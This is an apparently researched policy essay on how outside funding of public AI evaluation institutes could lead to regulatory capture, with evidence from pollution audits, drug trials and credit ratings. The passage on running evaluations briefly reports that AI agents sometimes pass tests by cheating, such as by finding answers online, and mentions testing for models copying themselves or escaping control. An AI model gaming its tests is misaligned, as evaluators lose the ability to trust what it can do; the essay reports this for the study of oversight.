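# Outside funding of public AI evaluation capacity and the risk of capture

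## What public AI evaluation needs and who can pay for it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that build advanced models, run these tests on their own products before release. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies, usually called AI institutes, to run them too, so that they don't have to take a company's word on whether its product could help someone make a chemical weapon.

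Public evaluation capacity is the staff, money, computing power, methods and model access that a government needs to assess AI risk for itself. Most governments are short of all of these. Companies, charitable foundations and wealthy donors have offered to fill part of the gap with cash, engineers, computing time or free use of models. Some of these companies build the models that public institutes test. Such help could distort what public evaluators study, find or publish. The extent of this risk depends partly on what an evaluation requires and on how little governments now spend.

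### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first needs access to the model. Most advanced models sit on the developer's servers, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's reply. That is enough for testing a product already on sale. Testing before release requires the developer's agreement, and so does testing a model with its safeguards off, because developers do not normally sell that version. UK AISI, the British institute, has secured access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that has housed it, but this access depends on the developers' consent. In a House of Commons exchange in May 2026, reported in Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing millions of sexualised images, and asked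 whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that the law already covered some of those images and that discussions on further policy were under way.

Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. An evaluator can therefore test them without permission if it has its own computers. The US centre has tested several such models from Chinese companies. NIST, its parent agency, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and the centre later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An institute that gets little cooperation from developers can still test open-weight models, which is one way that access influences what it evaluates.

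The next step is designing the tests, which is slow and depends on specialists. To test whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, someone who knows chemistry has to break the work into steps, identify the ones that would stop a novice, write tasks that measure help with those steps without publishing a recipe, and decide what counts as a pass. A score also means little without a comparison, so evaluators may have people attempt the same tasks with and without the model. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published one called DualChem through a partnership with the US centre. It is meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The AI Security Institute lists research on cyber attacks, on whether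 models can copy themselves or escape human control, and on their power to influence people's views, all of which require expertise outside chemistry.

Running a test was cheap when it was just a list of questions. Models now work as agents, taking long chains of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and one attempt at breaking into a simulated network can last hours. Evaluators repeat each attempt because results vary, and they try different instructions and tools because a clumsy set-up makes a model look weaker than it is. All of this uses computing power, both for the model and for the simulated network. UK AISI's free software framework, Inspect, handles much of the routine work, but people still have to read what the model did. An agent can pass a test by cheating, such as by finding the answer online, and the problem is common enough that the US centre has published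 an article about it on its research blog at NIST.

Testing safeguards is a separate job, in which skilled attackers try to get the model to do things its developer has forbidden. They need the developer to allow this, because an ordinary customer who sent the same requests would probably lose their account.

The final need is reporting, which has three audiences. The developer needs the details to repair faults. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, said in a written answer of March 2026 on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that UK AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. Ministers need a judgement about risk. The public usually gets a thinner account, understandably, because a full description of how to break a model would help others break it. UK AISI has published a finding that, on cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models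 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Writing that up costs little money, but a harsh report on a closed model could jeopardise access to the next one, which the developer controls.

### The public bodies

UK AISI has the most resources. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though the minister's letter about the change (DSIT, *Letter AI Security Institute*) still included risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. By DSIT's account, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. Some of its senior people come from developers. One research director worked at Google DeepMind, and the vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute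 also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which its budget figure does not include. In July 2026 the government decided to break up DSIT and move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

The American body's name and remit have both changed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, launched it as the AI Safety Institute to carry out President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Purdue University's partner page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, reproduces wording under which CAISI was to be industry's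 main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. A NIST slide deck (2026) lists the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas, and its present duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre therefore had to both promote an industry and test its products even before anyone offered it outside money, and it still does. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports.

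The EU AI Office, which the European Commission opened in 2024, differs in having legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so it isn't comparable with UK AISI's count of technical staff.

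Canada and Australia run smaller institutes. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia announced one a year later, with A$29.9 million to set it up. These sums can support research and participation in joint testing with other countries, but can hardly fund a full programme of tests on every major release.

### Budgets, and the gap with developers

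*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Official figures support this, with some qualifications.

In the US, members of Congress cite the same figure of $10 million for the centre in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), as part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST and $1.85 billion for the agency as a whole. The centre's share is about half of one per cent of NIST's money. The $10 million is a maximum, whereas the $55 million is a minimum. Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million to the centre, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service.

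The spending plan from DSIT (2025) gives UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which a footnote describes as enough to maintain current operations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million. One-eighth is therefore right for the current year, but the ratio would be nearer one-ninth against the previous year's £66 million, which the institute's website still lists.

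The ratio will probably not hold. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI another £120 million. If the government spread that evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's present funding. Congress may also increase CAISI's funding. A House bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

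The difference between British and American public funding for AI evaluation is tiny compared with what developers spend. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI alone spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. At that rate, the company would spend CAISI's annual allocation in between six and seven hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since testing a model costs far less than building one. But evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of people, and the funding gap seriously hurts evaluators' ability to hire.

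UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000), which is generous for the civil service. Anthropic advertised research engineering posts that year at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed bringing them in for "tours of duty". Pay was a problem before the current boom. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* cites a February 2023 government audit that named uncompetitive pay among the reasons NIST struggled to attract specialists. The American budget is also tight. If each employee costs about $250,000 in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for about forty people and leaves nothing for computing.

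### The routes by which money and help arrive

Outside funding means money or other resources for a public task that do not come from general taxation. It reaches evaluators by seven main routes, listed in the table alongside taxation.

| Route | Who decides the amount | Who can withdraw it | What it is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | The legislature, on the government's proposal | The legislature at the next budget; ministers, within limits | The body's legal remit and the government's priorities |
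| Gift | The donor | The donor, before payment or by not giving again | Whatever the gift agreement states, from nothing to a single project |
| Pooled fund | Each contributor, for its own share | Each contributor, for its own share | The fund's stated theme and its common rules for choosing projects |
| Affiliated foundation | Donors, in response to the foundation's appeals | Donors; the foundation's board, project by project | The mission of one agency, and often a project that a donor favours |
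| In-kind support | The supplier, which also sets the value it puts on the help | The supplier, sometimes at once | The supplier's own staff, machines or models |
| Membership fee | The organisation, through its scale of fees | Any member, by leaving | Membership rights, such as a seat or a vote |
| Contract | The client and the contractor, by negotiation | Either side, on the contract's terms; the client by not renewing | A specified piece of work |
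| Levy | The legislature, or a regulator under powers from it | Only the legislature or that regulator | The oversight of the industry that pays |

Tax funding is less secure than a table of figures suggests. DSIT calls its four-year figures a guide and keeps the right to move money away from work that does not deliver what it expected. A tax-funded institute also still depends on the government, which may want a thriving AI industry as much as it wants candid reports about that industry.

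A public agency needs legal authority to accept private gifts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relies on a statute that lets the government take gifts "made unconditionally" for the benefit of the health service. The CDC also has an affiliated foundation, a nonprofit created by law to raise private money for one agency, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. NIST had no such foundation when the Federation of American Scientists proposed one. A pooled fund combines money from several donors under a single selection procedure. The main British example is the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

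Contracts matter most outside government. Developers hire third-party evaluators, organisations that belong neither to the developer nor to the state, and usually choose which one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. That is too strong for models UK AISI has tested, but UK AISI does not test everything. A levy takes the choice of evaluator away from the payer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by compulsory fees from the firms it regulates, so a bank has to pay even if it dislikes the regulator's findings.

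In-kind support is the hardest kind of funding to value. A developer that donates credits (prepaid use of its models) counts them at the price it charges customers, though its own cost may be much lower. The recipient can spend them only on that developer's models. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect biological threats, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At face value, the full £200 million would exceed three years of UK AISI's planned core budget.

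## What capture means and how funding could cause it

Critics of private money in public evaluation usually call the danger capture, a term from the study of regulation. People use it loosely, for anything from a friendly lunch to a bribed official. In the stricter sense, a public body is captured when a particular group's influence consistently shifts the body's work away from the public interest and towards that group. Each part of that definition is hard to prove.

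### From Stigler to a stricter test

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. The state's powers are valuable to companies because it can compel people in ways they can't. An industry might seek four favours: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. A cash subsidy is less attractive than it looks because it draws in new firms that take a share. Controls on entry protect existing firms from these rivals.

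Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States set lower limits where rail hauls were short and trucks therefore competed hardest, and higher limits where farms had many trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

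Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have long identified it with the idea. Its weak point is the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", an overstatement that a critique in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists first among the article's faults. Stigler also wanted researchers to infer a law's purpose from who benefited. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes someone richer, so a search for winners is bound to find some.

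Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture must offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive isn't enough. Hardly any case passes this test. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation comes closest. Stigler reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive. They accept that their test will miss some real cases because they think false accusations are far more common.

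Defining the public interest is difficult, and so is making the comparison that the test requires. Engstrom (2013) complains that any charge of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual, which for an evaluator is what it would have done without the funder. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can define the public interest, so that capture means moving policy away from what a law intended. This doesn't help much with CAISI, which Congress has not yet established in law. An evaluator's published mission might define it instead. By that standard, a body set up to find dangerous abilities in AI models serves the public when it looks where they are most likely to be and reports what it finds.

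Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the regulator, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulator or a complete replacement. Capture can produce extra rules, as Stigler expected, but it can also make oversight laxer, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". This is the form to expect in an evaluator that has no power to keep rivals out of a market. Such an evaluator might leave a risk untested, soften a finding or hold back a report.

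Capture could benefit a group other than the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names education, healthcare, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens, and any of these might want to influence a regulator. A foundation with firm views on AI risk could also try to influence one.

### Problems that resemble capture

Capture can happen when everyone involved is honest, unlike bribery, in which an official takes money in return for a favour. A grant to an institution need not enrich anyone who works there.

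An evaluator has a conflict of interest as soon as it gets part of its budget from a company whose models it tests, even if every report it writes is sound. Disclosure and recusal from certain decisions can address the conflict without anyone having to prove that a result was distorted. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable in this way, and political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

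An evaluator may also agree with a developer because the developer is right. Suppose a company says its new model can't help a novice grow a pathogen, and an evaluator it funds tests the model properly and finds the same. The company benefits, but its funding hasn't distorted the result. Kwak (2014) warns in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, which studies American bank regulators, that a decision that turned out badly may have been reasonable at the time. If a model passes its tests and later causes harm, capture could be the explanation, but so could bad luck or a rushed evaluation.

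Donor agenda-setting is a funder's influence over which questions an evaluator studies, whether or not it also affects the answers. A foundation worried about engineered pandemics might pay for biology tests, and an institute that takes the money will do more work on biology and perhaps less on fraud. Every result may be accurate, and biology may be the right priority. Agenda-setting becomes capture only if the donor deliberately and steadily shifts the work away from what the public needs.

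Political interference comes from the evaluator's own government. In November 2026, ABC News described a request that CAISSI staff report informally to a White House office. This counts as political interference unless a company or another outside group arranged it.

### How money could bend an evaluator

The simplest mechanism is fear of losing the money. Take an imaginary evaluator with a budget of £20 million a year, a quarter of it from one developer. If its reports are ones the developer can live with, there is still a 10% chance that the developer won't renew, because companies change their plans. An adverse report raises the chance to 50%. The report therefore has an expected cost of

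£5 million × (0.50 − 0.10) = £2 million a year,

or a tenth of the budget. If each post costs £125,000, that is 16 people. The developer hasn't threatened anybody. The evaluator's director only has to believe that the odds have moved.

The same calculation suggests that softening a report is more tempting than suppressing it. If a milder version, with the worst finding in an appendix, would raise the chance of non-renewal to only 20%, the expected cost falls to £500,000, and the director can reason that the finding is still published. Splitting the gift among several developers helps only if the report doesn't offend them all. If five developers gave £1 million each and only the one criticised took offence, the expected cost of the harsh report would be £400,000. But if a report offended all five, for example by concluding that no developer's safeguards stop a determined attacker, the expected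 cost would be £2 million again.

An evaluator loses no funding by criticizing a company that gives it none, so one that yielded to funding pressure would be gentler with its funders than with other companies whose models did equally badly. It would publish late when a renewal was near, and tone down drafts after funders had seen them. Dated drafts would make it possible to check for this. Statistics would help less, because even the 30 or so models UK AISI has evaluated, spread over a handful of developers, would be a small sample. Banking offers a possible example. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American regulator that collected fees from the lenders it supervised, seemed to court them with the promise of lax regulation. It also let one of them, IndyMac, backdate new capital so that it looked healthier than it was. Other fields have studied much more closely how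 often the source of funding changes the findings.

A funder can also influence which questions an evaluator asks without changing its findings. The obvious way is to give grants for named projects, but staff who know what a funder likes may also stop proposing anything else. This matters because tests influence what developers build. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the benchmarks that last define what counts as progress, and so steer research as well as measure it. To detect a funder's influence, an outsider could take a list of risks drawn up by people with no stake in the matter and compare how much of it the evaluator covered before and after the funding. Grant agreements and rejected proposals would help explain any change. A gap in coverage would show that the donor had shaped the agenda, but calling it capture would require some evidence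 that the donor wanted those risks to go untested.

An evaluator that relies on a developer for money may also rely on it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the industry's superior knowledge, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely. Developers also control access to their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Suppose a company tells an evaluator which version it will release, how the filters work and which internal tests are worth repeating. Even if all of this is true, the evaluator could end up testing the areas where the company expects to do well.

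This kind of dependence should be easy to document, because an evaluator can record which data it gathered itself, what it requested but didn't receive, and whether it tested the model the company released. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't secure a pass by withholding information. Repeated passes based on little evidence would be a warning sign.

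A shared outlook is harder to identify. Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for officials coming to see the world as the industry does. He thinks they are more inclined to believe people they identify with, look up to or know socially, and he cites experiments in which slight cues were enough to produce such effects. In one, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another, researchers named some people "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and the stars got better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a visitor he took for an employee of a new consumer protection bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

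A funder could strengthen these ties by paying for contact, such as joint workshops and regular calls with its engineers. But staff can also be loyal to groups that oppose industry. Kwak gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join with strong views about protecting the environment, and which some critics say environmental groups have captured. People who become AI evaluators because they fear AI might stand up to a developer but be too trusting of a foundation that shares their fear.

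Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, since people always have several reasons for what they believe. One could give the same anonymised test results to evaluators with and without ties to the developer and compare their verdicts. Even then, Carpenter and Moss would want proof that the developer had set out to shape opinion.

Career prospects can influence staff even when their employer receives no gift. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of American financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. AI evaluators can earn far more at a developer than in government. An article in ProMarket that proposes tests for undue influence starts from the observation that regulators, like everyone else, care about their careers. Outside funding that pays for secondments or fellowships adds to this influence, because the staff and the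 funder get to know each other. Employment records would show who left for which company. Researchers could then check whether those who joined a developer had judged its models more favorably in their last year than the colleagues who stayed. Evaluators who want a job at a developer might instead be more critical of its models, since finding a fault that its own engineers missed is a good way to impress the company.

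### What policy experts reported

Nobody seems to have measured capture in AI evaluation. The nearest evidence concerns AI policy in general. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics, report on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people in civil society, including three in the EU and one in Britain. The interviewer showed participants a table of ways in which industry might influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and invited additions. Two members of the research team then coded the transcripts independently.

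| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate towards some risks and away from others, and promote their own metrics |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape university research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
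| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and to admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money and flattering invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay in committees that write AI standards |
| Information overload | 1 | A flood of industry comments to NIST |

If these experts are right, a company gets further by influencing what people think the problem is than by giving money to politicians. That is consistent with the worry about who chooses an evaluator's questions. But the numbers are counts of interviews in which an expert thought a channel important, not measures of how often companies use it or whether it works, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers. The sample wasn't random, and some interviewees came through people the researchers knew. The researchers approached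 nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models, which avoided one bias but excluded the people who best knew what those companies were trying to do. The researchers also looked only for harmful influence. Gifts from supporters of RAND, the research organisation where the lead author held a fellowship, paid for the work.

Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their study that way. Some of the testimony does concern funding, however. One academic said that companies pay for government posts that have no public budget. The former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise made congressional offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. That could be a result of capture or of lawmakers understanding the subject, and it isn't possible to tell which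 from an interview.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They divided capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 articles, most often attempts to control the public story or to get around existing law. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A news story describing a mechanism also falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss would accept as proof.

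### Developers who lobby for a public evaluator

In October 2024, leading AI companies asked Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in law. Paul Winfree, a former director of budget policy under President Trump, called this "classic regulatory capture" in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He argued that the companies were choosing their own regulator and could use it to stifle competition. He thought the institute's origins made this worse, because an executive order had created it and $10 million of its money came from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. He also objected to its staff, naming Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%.

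In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". A developer might want a public evaluator for the same reason, so that it could present its models as government-endorsed and argue against stricter oversight. The former congressional staffer in the AIES study suggested that large companies may also want their existing practices made into rules, so that their competitors have to bear the same costs.

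But Winfree's evidence meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. He shows that companies acted but not that the institute's work had moved away from the public interest, and a request to put the institute on a legal footing is poor evidence of that. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about Olney's letter, which records what an interested lawyer expected of the commission, not what it did. Stigler's theory also depends on the state's power to compel, and the institute had no power to license a model or keep one off the market. Two AIES interviewees doubted the motive too. One thought AI companies had too little commercial success to worry about keeping rivals out, which was truer in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

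The charge of capture is weakest when developers ask for the evaluator to get more money, as OpenAI did in 2026, according to ABC News. Olney thought railways could benefit from supervision that did very little, whereas a bigger testing budget would seem to let the evaluator do more. Wei and colleagues list agencies too poorly funded to do their job among the possible results of capture, and they suggest that fully funding NIST could make government less reliant on industry's expertise. Money from Congress would also remove the renewal problem. If taxpayers supplied the developer's £5 million in the example above, the developer could no longer withdraw it after an adverse report, though it could still lobby for cuts.

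Companies that lobby for an evaluator could capture it by shaping the terms of the law. They might press for a statute that lets them edit the evaluator's reports, or one that imposes testing costs only the largest developers can afford. Comparing the final text with the companies' proposals would give some evidence of this. So would checking, a few years later, whether the companies that lobbied were getting gentler reports than those that hadn't.

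Moss and Carpenter conclude from the research in their book that capture is rarely absolute, and they think officials can often reduce it without abolishing a captured agency. So even if Winfree was right about capture, that alone would not justify his call for Congress to reject any attempt to write the institute into law.

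## Evidence from other fields that the payer changes the finding

An evaluator that fears losing a funder has a reason to soften its reports, but it also has a reputation to protect and may be honest. Researchers have studied which motive prevails in pollution auditing, drug trials and credit rating. In nearly all of this work, the payer is also the party being assessed, like a developer that hires someone to test its own model. Researchers know much less about payers who care about the result but aren't being assessed, such as foundations.

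### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A 1996 court order required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

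The rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

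The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these repeat readings backchecks.
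4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. For particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59% over. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

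The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

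The effect on pollution is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, apparently because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine.

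The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the auditors' honesty came from no longer being paid by the plants. The changes may also depend on one another. Even with central payment, a plant could look for a lenient auditor if assignment weren't random, or bribe a randomly assigned one if there were no backchecks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an honest auditor would lose money.

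There is some limited evidence on the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although the source of the auditors' pay had not changed. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers call the second tentative. But if checks and bonuses caused most of the improvement, an evaluator that takes industry money could become much more reliable without giving the money up.

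The old system was also easy to improve on. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called it a "disingenuous" baseline, since some Indian states already used random, independent audits for small engineering works such as school buildings. That seems fair. An AI evaluator that publishes its methods and actually runs its tests would start from a better position than an auditor who may never have sampled the chimney's emissions.

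Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee and can't choose their auditor, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. The case study gives no results for the statewide scheme. India's 2025 national audit rules follow the experiment only in part. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

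### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on the question, though nobody has assigned sponsors to trials at random. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues, which pooled 75 papers that compared trials by source of funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The table gives the review's main results. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in trials with industry sponsors.

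| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug or device appears to work | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored trials did. The result on harms is too imprecise to be useful.

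The industry trials did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), which a reader who checked only the methods would miss.

Such comparisons are weakened because sponsors choose what to test. A company may pay for trials of drugs it already has good reason to believe in, and these drugs would do well whoever paid. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. Effexor came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding.

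Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved, which is about half of the average advantage. The effect was larger in comparisons between trials with rival industry sponsors. The overall effect comes mainly from antidepressants, and it was not statistically significant among antipsychotics, a much smaller group. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored even if an author had only declared a tie to the manufacturer. Excluding those cases reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations.

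Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials that favoured the manufacturer's drug were more likely to be published, and including the unpublished ones shrank the gap. The gap also shrank with pre-registration, which means publicly recording a trial before it starts and which leading medical journals began to require in 2005. Oostrom found no sign that companies had biased the design of these trials in ways she could observe, such as dosage or length. If AI evaluation works similarly, reports withheld from the public are a greater concern than false scores.

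Mixed funding may reduce the problem without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. However, companies may look for partners when they are less sure of a drug, which could also explain the difference.

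### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. American agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), a summary of a study published in full in 2012.

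One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P also charged issuers, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer some $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The rise occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees caused it.

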